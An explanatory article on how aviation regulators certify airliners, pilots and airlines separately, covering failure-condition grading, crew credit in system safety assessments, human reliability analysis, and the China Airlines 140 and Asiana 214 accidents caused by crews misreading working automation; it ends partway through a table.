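# Certifying pilots and automation as a team in aviation

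## What is approved when an aircraft is certified

In aircraft certification, a government regulator confirms that an aircraft design meets published safety requirements. The two regulators with the most influence over airliners are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to them for a type certificate, which covers the design and therefore every aircraft of that type. The requirements for large aeroplanes are in Part 25 of the US aviation regulations and in EASA's CS-25. Most paragraph numbers match, so 25.1309 covers system failures in both. The requirements change often. EASA's *CS-25 Large Aeroplanes* lists 28 amendments between the first issue in October 2003 and December 2023.

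An airliner spends most of a flight under automatic control while two pilots monitor the automation. The flight's safety depends on the equipment, the pilots, and how well the pilots understand what the equipment is doing. Regulators have well-established ways of judging equipment and of judging pilots, but it is less settled whether they should judge safety for the equipment, the crew, or both together.

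### Three separate approvals

The FAA lists the approval of designs, the certification of pilots and the approval of airline operations as separate parts of its work.

To get the design approved, the manufacturer submits analyses and the results of ground and flight tests, and the regulator decides whether they show that the design complies with the requirements. Test pilots fly the aircraft during this work, and other pilots may try out its cockpit. These pilots stand in for the thousands who will fly the type later.

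Pilots qualify individually. According to the FAA's summary of pilot certificates, a pilot in the United States needs a type rating to fly any aircraft that has jet engines or weighs more than 12,500 pounds (about 5.7 tonnes). Each rating covers one type of aircraft, and the pilot earns it by passing a test, which for airliners is usually held in a simulator. The examiner can fail the pilot but has no authority over the aircraft's design.

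The airline needs its own approval. According to the FAA's *Introduction to Certification*, this process covers the company's programs, methods and systems, and is meant to give confidence that the company can keep complying and can manage its risks. Inspectors also look at the aircraft, but only to check that each one conforms to its type design, as described in the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*.

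No official in this sequence measures how safely a particular captain and first officer fly a particular aircraft with its automation. An airline's recurrent simulator checks come closest, since two pilots often take them together, but the instructor still grades people against a design that is already fixed. Pilots and aircraft are approved separately because airlines make up crews from a roster, and two pilots may meet for the first time an hour before departure. Separate approvals allow any qualified pair to fly any aircraft of the type.

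Each approval rests on assumptions about the other two. Engineers assume a trained crew, and training departments assume an aircraft that behaves as its manuals describe. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, lists 29 findings. The first is that pilots frequently reduce safety risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Observers on normal flights had recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of them. Very few such flights end in an accident, partly because the pilots deal with the problem.

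### What the automation does

Pilots once spent most of their time flying by hand. They now spend most of it monitoring systems, as the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) observed. The systems in question fall into a few groups:

- The **autopilot** moves the control surfaces to hold or change the aircraft's attitude, heading and altitude. A related function, the flight director, shows the pilot which way to steer and leaves the steering to the pilot.
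- The **autothrottle**, or autothrust, sets engine power.
- The **flight management system** is a computer that holds the route and works out the lateral and vertical path, along with matters such as thrust and fuel.
- **Envelope protection** keeps the aircraft within the speeds and attitudes at which it can fly safely. On some types the flight control computers limit what the pilot can command.

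Typically, the crew enter a route, the flight management system calculates a path and a speed for each part of it, and the autopilot and autothrottle carry these out. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016) assigns planning the path to the flight management system and executing it to the flight guidance system. "Flight guidance system" is the FAA's collective term for autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust.

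Automation of this kind has improved safety a good deal. One of the working group's examples is US Airways flight 1549, which ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. Accident investigators found that protection against too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air had helped.

The pilots keep authority and responsibility. The US design rule in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires the manufacturer to give each pilot a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrust. The FAA's advice to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), adds that the pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times. One is the pilot flying, even when the autopilot is on, and the other monitors and steps in if necessary. The FAA also cautions against describing cockpit automation in terms of levels, because pilots switch the functions on and off independently, and the combinations between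 all on and all off have no natural order.

### Modes and automation surprises

Each function has several modes, which are settings that determine what the automation controls and what target it follows. In one climb mode, for example, the crew selects a vertical speed, such as 1,500 feet per minute. The autopilot holds that vertical speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle holds the airspeed by adjusting thrust. In another climb mode, thrust stays at a set level and the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, so the rate of climb depends on how much thrust the engines deliver.

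Near the aircraft's ceiling, if the crew select a vertical speed that the engines cannot sustain, the autopilot keeps raising the nose and the airspeed falls. In October 2004 the crew of Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701 climbed to 41,000 feet in vertical speed mode and arrived with critically low energy. The aircraft crashed, and US investigators called the crew's use of the mode a misuse of automation.

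Pilots read the current mode from short labels on their displays, but some mode changes happen automatically. The FAA notes that digital systems have brought more modes and more automatic changes between them, and that a poorly thought-out design can confuse the crew. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports a common definition of mode confusion, in which the crew believe the system is in one mode when it is in another, and so give it the wrong commands or respond to it wrongly. Automation surprise is a broader term for any event in which automation does something the crew did not expect or do not understand. Either a misread mode or a faulty sensor can cause one.

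Neither problem is new. In 1996, an FAA human factors team said, in a passage reproduced in *Understanding Autoflight*, that it frequently heard about such surprises. Seventeen years later, after manufacturers had redesigned some displays and airlines had changed their training, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. This figure doesn't measure how often the errors occur per flight, but it does show that the changes had at most partly solved the problem.

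### Grades of failure

Paragraph 25.1309 covers equipment failures. It is applied to failure conditions, meaning the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people aboard. For example, the loss of all hydraulic power is a failure condition, whereas a leaking pump is a failure. In a system safety assessment, the manufacturer lists these conditions, grades each by severity, and shows that the more severe a condition is, the less probable it is.

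The grades and limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), whose terms match EASA's. The last column gives the development assurance level that normally goes with each grade.

| Failure condition | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on the crew | Probability limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None | E |
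| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Significantly more work | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | Too overloaded or distressed to be reliable | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

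The probabilities are averages. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 60,000 hours each, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition at the major limit would occur about 600 times, one at the hazardous limit about six times, and one at the catastrophic limit 0.06 times, which in practice means never.

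The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so it set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA has kept these figures because aircraft designed with them, together with its other guidance, have proved acceptably safe in service.

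The budget covered only equipment. Accidents from every other cause, including pilot error, made up the remaining nine tenths. An accident in which pilots misread automation that was working correctly is hard to place in either group.

The numerical limits also matter less than they may seem to. The FAA accepts a calculated value up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic limit, because data on component failures are rarely precise. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

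The table includes crews only as people affected by a failure, but in the assessment the manufacturer may also count on them to detect and correct a failure. This practice is known as crew credit.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit board will fail from the records of many similar parts. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever the right combination of inputs occurs. A second computer running the same program does not protect against this, because it will make the same mistake at the same moment.

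The FAA's definitions reflect this difference. A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause failures but does not count as one. The FAA applies its probability figures only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and a design mistake is hard to classify that way.

Engineers cannot find the missing rate by testing. One test rig would need about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and after a change to the program, the earlier hours might no longer be valid evidence. The FAA's own argument is that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but with a complex one they may be unable to determine every state it can enter, or the number of tests may be too large to be practical.

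Manufacturers therefore use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effect of a failure, the more rigorous the work, from level A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to level E for those with no effect on safety. Under DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software, tests at level C must exercise every statement in the program. At level B they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision. At level A the developer must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

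An assurance level is evidence of how carefully people did the work, and there is no accepted way to convert level A into a probability of 10⁻⁹. The method also relies on engineers being able to specify in advance what the software should do, which is one reason it suits machine learning poorly.

Part of this work is to check that the requirements are complete and correct. But a program can meet every requirement and still surprise the pilot who uses it. A separate paragraph, 25.1302, covers cockpit design and crew errors.

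### Equipment, crew and team

Suppose air traffic control has told the crew of a descending airliner to cross a certain point at 10,000 feet. The automation is in a path mode, so the autopilot follows the descent path from the flight management system. A tailwind pushes up the airspeed until the aircraft can no longer hold both the path and the speed. The automation changes to a speed mode, and the autopilot raises the nose to contain the speed, so the aircraft drifts above the path. A label changes on each pilot's display, but both pilots are busy with a radio call about a new runway, and the aircraft crosses the point at 11,500 feet.

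The equipment, judged alone, performed correctly. It changed mode as designed and displayed the change, and no component failed. The crew are also qualified, and either of them could explain both modes on the ground. An examiner might criticise their monitoring, but they were doing necessary work. The crew and automation still failed as a team, because the aircraft was 1,500 feet too high at a point where another aircraft might have been.

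Airlines told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that mode changes of this type were common, and some have pilots call out every change. In the group's analysis of observed flights, crews who made the correct callouts and cross-checks still sometimes suffered mode confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what the automation would do next and had briefed each other in more depth than their procedures required. This could be a reason to improve training, or a sign that the design requires more of pilots than the procedures specify.

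## How a safety assessment counts on the pilot

Paragraph 25.1309 covers equipment, but the effect of a failure often depends on how the crew respond. The manufacturer therefore has to decide in advance what it expects them to do.

The current US wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect in September 2024 and brought the US text close to EASA's. Subparagraph (b) sets the limits for each grade of failure condition and bans catastrophes from a single failure. Subparagraph (c) requires the aircraft and its systems to give the crew information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can take corrective action.

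The FAA's first draft of (c) made the manufacturer responsible for providing this information. Canada's regulator objected that a company could read the draft as a demand for documents or training, when the aim was an alert in the cockpit, so the FAA rewrote the sentence. At the request of Boeing and the regulators of Brazil and Canada, the FAA also added the words "in a timely manner", which brought the rule closer to EASA's.

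The FAA's circular AC 25.1309-1B and EASA's AMC 25.1309 describe accepted ways to comply. Manufacturers use ARP4761, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, for detailed methods. Its current revision, ARP4761A, was published in December 2023. A manufacturer may use other methods if the regulator agrees.

### From a function to a grade

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, consider how each function could be lost or go wrong, and grade how severe the result would be. They do this before the design is detailed because later requirements depend on the grade. Grading requires judgement, and the FAA calls it "necessarily qualitative".

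Cabin pressure is one example. Air flows into the cabin from the engines and leaves through an outflow valve, which a controller adjusts to keep the pressure safe. In a simplified design with a single controller, a controller failure could slowly open the valve at 37,000 feet, and the cabin air would thin over several minutes. People who are short of oxygen often feel well while their judgement fails, so a crew without a warning could lose consciousness before noticing anything wrong, which would be catastrophic.

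Now suppose that a horn sounds when the cabin air is as thin as it would be at 10,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, try to close the valve by hand and, if that does not work, descend. The passengers are uncomfortable and the crew are busy, but everyone lands safely. Engineers could reasonably grade this outcome as major. (Real aircraft must also meet a separate paragraph on pressurised cabins, which this example leaves out.)

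The failure is the same in both versions. Which grade the manufacturer may use depends on whether it can count on the crew, which the FAA allows within limits. The FAA treats the crew's ability to recognise and respond to a failure as an "alleviating factor", like a second system that can take over the same function. Engineers have to consider the information the crew receive, the complexity of the action, the crew's training and anything that makes the job harder, such as smoke, acceleration or a loss of communication.

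The FAA also tells manufacturers to work out what happens if the crew act late or not at all. If the result is severe, the failure may count as an unsafe operating condition, and the crew-alerting requirements in (c) then apply. Crew action may reduce the effects of a failure, but the manufacturer should not use it in place of sound system design. The circular gives no test for when crew action is being used that way, so the manufacturer and the regulator have to decide case by case.

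This reliance becomes awkward at one grade, hazardous. By definition, a hazardous condition may leave the crew too overloaded to be reliable. The manufacturer must still show that the aircraft and crew have enough capability left to keep the condition from becoming catastrophic, so its argument may include the crew.

### The conditions for crew credit

The FAA's conditions are spread over several chapters of the circular. Together they come to this:

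- The crew must have adequate warning. An alert can provide it, or the behaviour of the aircraft itself, such as the shaking that comes before a stall. Where the crew must act immediately, the warning has to rouse them.
- The warning must come while the aircraft and the crew can still prevent the worst outcome.
- The action must be one that the crew can realistically perform correctly when they need to, without exceptional skill or strength.
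- Dealing with the failure must not jeopardise their other safety tasks or overload them.
- The approved flight manual must describe the action.

The FAA adds that the credit should be consistent with service experience and acceptable human factors evaluations. "Human factors" is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use equipment.

Regulators assume a qualified but ordinary crew. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which also contains the neighbouring rule on cockpit design, allows the manufacturer to assume that pilots meet the operating rules and have trained on the equipment. This links the design approval to training that an airline will provide years later. The FAA therefore notes that engineers may have to recommend training when they grade a failure.

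A manufacturer's safety assessment can also count on crews to find faults before they matter. Some failures are latent, meaning that nobody detects them when they happen. A broken warning horn, for example, makes no difference until the crew need it. If the pilots test the horn before each flight, the fault can last for one flight at most, and the FAA lets the manufacturer assume that they do such tests correctly. The FAA still prefers automatic monitoring wherever it is practical and reliable.

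### Checking the assumption

When an assessment relies on the crew, the manufacturer must verify that the aircraft produces the indication in every flight phase and for every cause of the failure. It must also verify that pilots will recognise the indication and can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time.

Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists review these points together, drawing on service experience. They also consider what happens if the crew perform the action badly or not at all. The FAA says that in complicated cases the manufacturer may need to confirm the result in a simulator, on the ground or in flight. If the crew cannot satisfactorily do what the assessment requires, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

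Pilots can fail to recognise a problem even when the warning works. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Cyprus with its pressurisation control in the manual position. The cabin lost pressure and the warning horn sounded. The crew mistook it for the warning of an incorrect take-off configuration, which used the same sound on that aircraft. They lost consciousness, the aircraft flew on under automatic control until its fuel ran out near Athens, and all 121 people aboard died. Although no failure of the pressure controller started the sequence, the crew failed to make the response that the cabin pressure example relies on.

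A pilot's response time is just as easy to misjudge. The US Congress passed a certification law in 2020 after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. As that law instructed, the FAA's 2024 circular emphasises documenting failure modes and pilot response times. The circular doesn't set a standard response time, so the manufacturer has to justify one for each case.

### The final analysis, with numbers

In the last step, the system safety assessment, engineers show that the finished design meets the limits. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to the combinations of events that can cause it.

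Without crew credit, the cabin pressure design would not comply. A single controller failure would lead to a catastrophe, and subparagraph (b) forbids that however unlikely the failure is. Even if the manufacturer added a second controller, the probability of both failing could be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

With crew credit, the controller failure is classified as major and its limit is about 10⁻⁵, so the equipment may fail 10,000 times more often than it could without the credit. The single-failure problem also disappears, because a catastrophe now requires something else to go wrong. A crew mistake does not count as that second failure, since the FAA's definitions separate errors from failures.

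The horn now has to be dependable, because the crew's response depends on it. According to the FAA, if a failure without its warning would be catastrophic, the combination of the two must meet the catastrophic limit. Suppose the controller fails at the major limit:

- controller failure: 10⁻⁵ per flight hour
- horn failure: 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which mechanics would find at a test every 100 hours
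- chance that the horn has already failed when the crew need it: at most 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 10⁻⁴
- both together: 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The design just meets the limit. It also meets two limits in the 2024 rule for catastrophes caused by two failures, one of them latent. Once the horn has failed, the remaining risk must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the probability of the latent failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer would still have to show that adding more protection, such as a circuit that monitors the horn, was impractical.

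The change from catastrophic to major would normally take the controller's software from level A to level C, but the reduction is more limited here because the controller and the horn together can still cause a catastrophe. If the two are independent, ARP4754, the companion standard on aircraft development, allows either one to go down to level C while the other stays at level A, or both to be at level B.

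This calculation includes no figure for the pilots because EASA's AMC 25.1309 allows the analyst to take the probability that they will correct the failure as one, if they can recognise the indication and the action does not overload them. The FAA's 2024 wording, that the analyst may consider the action "satisfactorily accomplished", has the same effect on the calculation.

The assumption matters a good deal. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would have about 600 of these controller failures. The table shows how many would end in a catastrophe if some crews heard the horn but did not respond correctly.

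| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Catastrophes in the life of the fleet | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the analysis assumes | 0.06 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.66 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 6.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

If 1 crew in 100 failed, this one condition would use up the whole allowance of 10⁻⁷ that the British authority once set for all of Concorde's systems. Even with the FAA's threefold tolerance on the limit, crews could fail no more than about once in 5,000 times. If the controller failed less often than the rule allows, as manufacturers often do better than the minimum, crews could fail more often and still meet the limit. But the method doesn't require manufacturers to work out how reliable the crew would have to be.

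### Why crew error has no number

The FAA states twice in its circular that it does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. It gives no reason there, but the cabin pressure example suggests several.

Testing cannot supply the evidence. If 20 pilots face the failure in a simulator and all 20 respond correctly, their true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that crews err no more than once in 5,000 times, the manufacturer would need about 15,000 trials without an error. The pilots would also have to be as unprepared as on an ordinary flight, but volunteers in a test simulator expect something to go wrong.

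The rate also depends heavily on circumstances. The same crew may respond at once to a warning horn in cruise but miss it during a busy climb. Mistakes are also not always random. An alert that is easy to misread, like a software error and unlike a worn pump, is present in every aircraft of the type and can mislead one crew after another.

The FAA does accept figures for some events in which pilots play a part. An appendix to the circular lists values, mostly from studies by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, that manufacturers may use without further justification. For example, crews reject a take-off on about 1.5 flights in 10,000, and aircraft exceed their maximum operating speed on about 2 in 1,000. Researchers can count such events across large fleets, but they have no record to count for a crew's response to a failure that has never happened, in an aircraft that has not yet entered service.

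Manufacturers have been looking for a more systematic method that does not depend on such figures. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) modelled its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) on the functional hazard assessment. Analysts break down the crew's tasks and identify possible errors. They grade the effect of each error without any protections, then list the protections and grade the effect again with them in place. GAMA notes that such an analysis can catch errors too rare to appear in tests, and that testers who try to provoke an error may alert the pilots to it. Experts identify the errors by judgement, so the method gives a better list of what could go wrong but does not establish how often it will.

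### Human reliability analysis in nuclear power

The nuclear industry estimates the probability of operator error, a practice called human reliability analysis. Since the 1970s, its analysts have estimated the risk of a reactor accident with fault trees similar to those in aviation, but they include human failures alongside failed pumps and valves.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories set out the best-known early method in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst divides a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. SPAR-H, a simpler method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the same regulator, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight influences, including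 available time, stress, training and the quality of procedures. High stress doubles the probability of a diagnosis error, and barely adequate time multiplies it by ten. Under both conditions, an operator's probability of failing to diagnose the situation would be 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2.

Nobody should apply these figures directly to pilots, who rehearse the response to a loss of cabin pressure in simulators and probably do much better. But the method also accounts for how one person's mistake can make another's more likely, which matters for any two-pilot crew. Both pilots hear the same horn and see the same displays, and if one announces a wrong explanation, the other may accept it. Suppose each pilot has a 1 in 100 chance of misreading the horn. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread it once in 10,000 times, which would almost satisfy the table above. Under Swain and Guttmann's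 formula for moderate dependence, the chance that the second pilot fails after the first has failed is (1 + 6 × 0.01) / 7, or about 15%, so both would be wrong about 15 times in 10,000. At their high level of dependence, both would be wrong about 50 times in 10,000.

These numbers are uncertain. In an international study at the Halden simulator in Norway, analysts used different methods to predict how licensed reactor crews would handle simulated accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. The analysts' estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more.

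Nuclear analysts can tolerate this better than aircraft manufacturers could. They usually study one plant, with its own control room, procedures and staff, and use the results mainly to find weak points. The US regulator's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is about one event in 10,000 years of operation, so a human error probability of 1 in 100 can contribute usefully to the estimate. Against a limit of one in a billion flight hours, the same probability and its uncertainty would dominate most calculations that relied on the crew.

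### Should aviation do the same?

The best argument for using numbers is that the present method already uses one, a crew success probability of 1. This is the most favourable value possible, and the manufacturer does not have to show what would happen if it were slightly lower. The FAA is generally stricter about assumptions. When a critical assumption cannot be validated, it asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design, or proof that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. The conclusion would not hold for the cabin pressure design, because a crew failure rate of 1 in 1,000 puts it at 11 times the limit.

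Leaving out the figure can also hide how much the whole aircraft depends on its pilots. Each assessment may rely on a pilot response that is reasonable by itself, but no total shows how many such responses the manufacturer is counting on. The FAA does mention overreliance on the crew as something to consider when systems are closely connected. In 2006 the NTSB, the US accident investigator, was particularly concerned about assessments of critical systems that left out failures in the interaction between people and equipment.

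However, an official pilot error rate could easily make matters worse. A manufacturer would have a strong reason to argue for a low rate, because assuming pilots are ten times more reliable could let it leave out a redundant component. The regulator would have little evidence to dispute the figure. At present, specialists who doubt that pilots will recognise an alert can insist on a better one. With an accepted error rate, the manufacturer might keep the poor alert and include the expected pilot errors in its calculation.

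An error rate would also describe only part of what pilots do. They regularly deal with malfunctions and with situations that no engineer listed, and a safety assessment gives the equipment no credit for that. A method that counted pilots' errors but not their rescues would underestimate the aircraft's safety, although nobody knows by how much.

These objections apply strongly to using a crew error rate to show compliance, but much less to calculating how reliable the crew would have to be, which requires no data on pilots. For the cabin pressure design, the crew would have to succeed about 4,999 times in 5,000. Specialists could then judge whether a crew who have met the failure only in training could be that reliable with a particular horn at a particular moment in the flight. If they thought not, the manufacturer could add a second controller or a clearer warning while the design was still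 easy to change.

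## Nagoya 1994 and San Francisco 2013: crews misled by working automation

A system safety assessment starts from things that can fail. When airliners crashed at Nagoya in 1994 and San Francisco in 2013, their automation did what its designers intended, but the crews expected it to do something else.

### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R of the Taiwanese carrier China Airlines approached Nagoya from Taipei with 271 people aboard. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was monitoring. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever beneath the thrust levers. This engaged the mode for abandoning a landing, so thrust increased and the flight director began to display guidance for a climb.

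The aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to "disengage it", then to correct the height. The first officer pushed the control column forward. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, which were still in go-around mode, possibly hoping that they would help to regain the path.

Two surfaces on the tail control an airliner's pitch. The elevators respond directly to the control column. They are attached to the larger stabiliser, which tilts more slowly to take over steady loads, an adjustment called trim. On this aircraft a pilot could overpower the autopilot by pushing hard on the column, which Airbus intended as a safeguard against a faulty autopilot. But the push moved only the elevators. The autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and, because go-around mode required a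 climb, trimmed the nose up against the pilot. In about 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

For a while the two surfaces roughly cancelled each other out, and the aircraft sank back towards its normal path. The autopilots were off again after about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where they had moved it.

| Local time | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|
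| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | The first officer triggers the go-around lever |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | One of the pilots engages both autopilots |
| 20:14:57 | 550 ft | A protection against stalling adds thrust |
| 20:15:03 | 510 ft | The captain takes the controls |
| 20:15:11 | not given | Thrust rises again and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 ft | The nose drops and the aircraft dives |
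| 20:15:45 | ground | The aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

The stall protection made the situation worse by adding thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up, and with the stabiliser near its limit the pitch angle rose to 18 degrees. The captain probably still meant to land when he took over, but he could not stop the nose from rising and decided to go around. With full thrust the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crash killed 264 people and seriously injured the seven survivors.

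The commission found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode and twice reminded the first officer of it, so this was not the usual kind of mode confusion. The pilots seem not to have known how to leave the mode, or what it would do when one of them pushed the control column against it.

The design's history makes their confusion easier to understand. After an incident in 1985, Airbus changed the autopilot so that a force of about 15 kilograms on the column disconnected it, except in go-around mode and during the last part of an automatic landing. The same push would therefore have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but in go-around mode the autopilot responded by trimming the other way. The manual was also misleading about how to leave go-around mode. If a pilot selected a vertical speed, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared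 from the display, but part of the function remained active.

### The dispute over the causes at Nagoya

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed 12 factors without ranking them. Several concerned the design: a lever easy to trigger by accident, no warning that actively alerted the crew to the trim, and stall protection incompatible with an aircraft so far out of trim. Others concerned the crew, who continued the approach, coordinated poorly and transferred control late. The commission also blamed the unclear manual for the pilots' weak understanding of the automation.

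Crews of similar Airbus aircraft had fought the autopilot in 1985, 1989 and 1991, each time ending up badly out of trim. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that extended the 15-kilogram disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. The commission thought this would have prevented the dangerous trim at Nagoya. But Airbus had labelled the modification "recommended", not mandatory. China Airlines planned to install it when a flight control computer next needed repair, and none needed repair before the accident.

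France's accident investigators objected to much of this in comments that the commission printed with its report. They denied that the system was complicated. They argued that pilots learn from the start to disconnect automation they do not understand, and that the heavy force on the column was a clear sign of trouble. The first officer had trained for this hazard in a simulator in 1992. The French also said that official investigators had attributed the 1989 and 1991 incidents to how the crews operated the aircraft, and that another alarm could do harm because cockpits already had many.

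The Taiwanese representative broadly accepted the report but defended the captain, arguing that he took control as soon as he could detect that something was wrong. The captain could not feel the force on the first officer's column, the trim wheels were unlit, and the aircraft seemed to be heading for the runway.

The French argument, that the design is safe provided the pilots disconnect the autopilot, resembles crew credit. Disconnecting it early enough would have worked at Nagoya, but four crews in nine years had struggled against the autopilot instead, which makes it hard to blame the individuals alone. The captain's simulator syllabus did not include the exercise that the first officer had done, and the commission could not establish how the first officer's session had gone. In August 1994 the French authority made the modification compulsory.

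### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people aboard. The pilot flying was an airline captain still in training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot was observing.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the crew's problems to the descent. Controllers had asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and at that point the aircraft was far too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode, in which the autopilot flies the aircraft to the altitude the crew have selected. According to an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot had selected 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier,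 in case of a missed approach, and had apparently forgotten. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to HOLD mode, which leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator, explained that Boeing created HOLD to give pilots more control. On older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to make a temporary thrust change.

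In flight level change, the autopilot normally holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, so an inactive autothrottle does no harm. Here the autopilot was also off, so no automatic system was controlling the speed. None of the three pilots noticed the HOLD label. The pilot flying believed that speed control would resume by itself, and that the autothrottle would "wake up" if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 had such a feature, but it did not operate in HOLD.

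The automation might still have prevented the crash. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors on a visual approach and then turning one back on. If both switches had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. The pilot monitoring followed the practice loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

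At 500 feet, where Asiana's rules required a stable approach, the speed was exactly 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly high. But the engines were at idle, the speed was still falling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the appropriate 700. At that rate it would reach the ground in 25 seconds. The crew should have gone around, but they did not recognise the problem until about 200 feet and began the go-around below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away. It struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

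The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's poor management of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring and late go-around. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor, along with fatigue, poor communication between the pilots and weak supervision by the instructor. The trainee had had little practice flying the 777 by hand because Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible.

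Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that the autothrottle should have kept protecting it after the pilot moved the levers. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this behaviour. Boeing rejected the finding that its automation had contributed. The board leaned towards Asiana's view, since it wanted both a simpler design and better training. It also noted that Boeing had designed the aircraft's low-speed alert for cruise, and that the alert was poorly suited to an approach, where the crew need time for the engines to speed up.

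### Experiments on automation surprise

Twenty years before the Asiana accident, Sarter and Woods at Ohio State University had begun to test how well pilots understood such systems. Most research on automation surprise stems from their work. Earl Wiener had already asked Boeing 757 pilots for their opinions in the 1980s. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods collected accounts of actual surprises and then built an experiment around them.

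Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours on the type, and six were finishing their training for it. The simulator was a simple trainer for the flight management system. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controllers, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilot what the automation would do next or how he or she would deal with an event.

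Fewer than six of the pilots had difficulty with routine work, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse in the unusual situations.

| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
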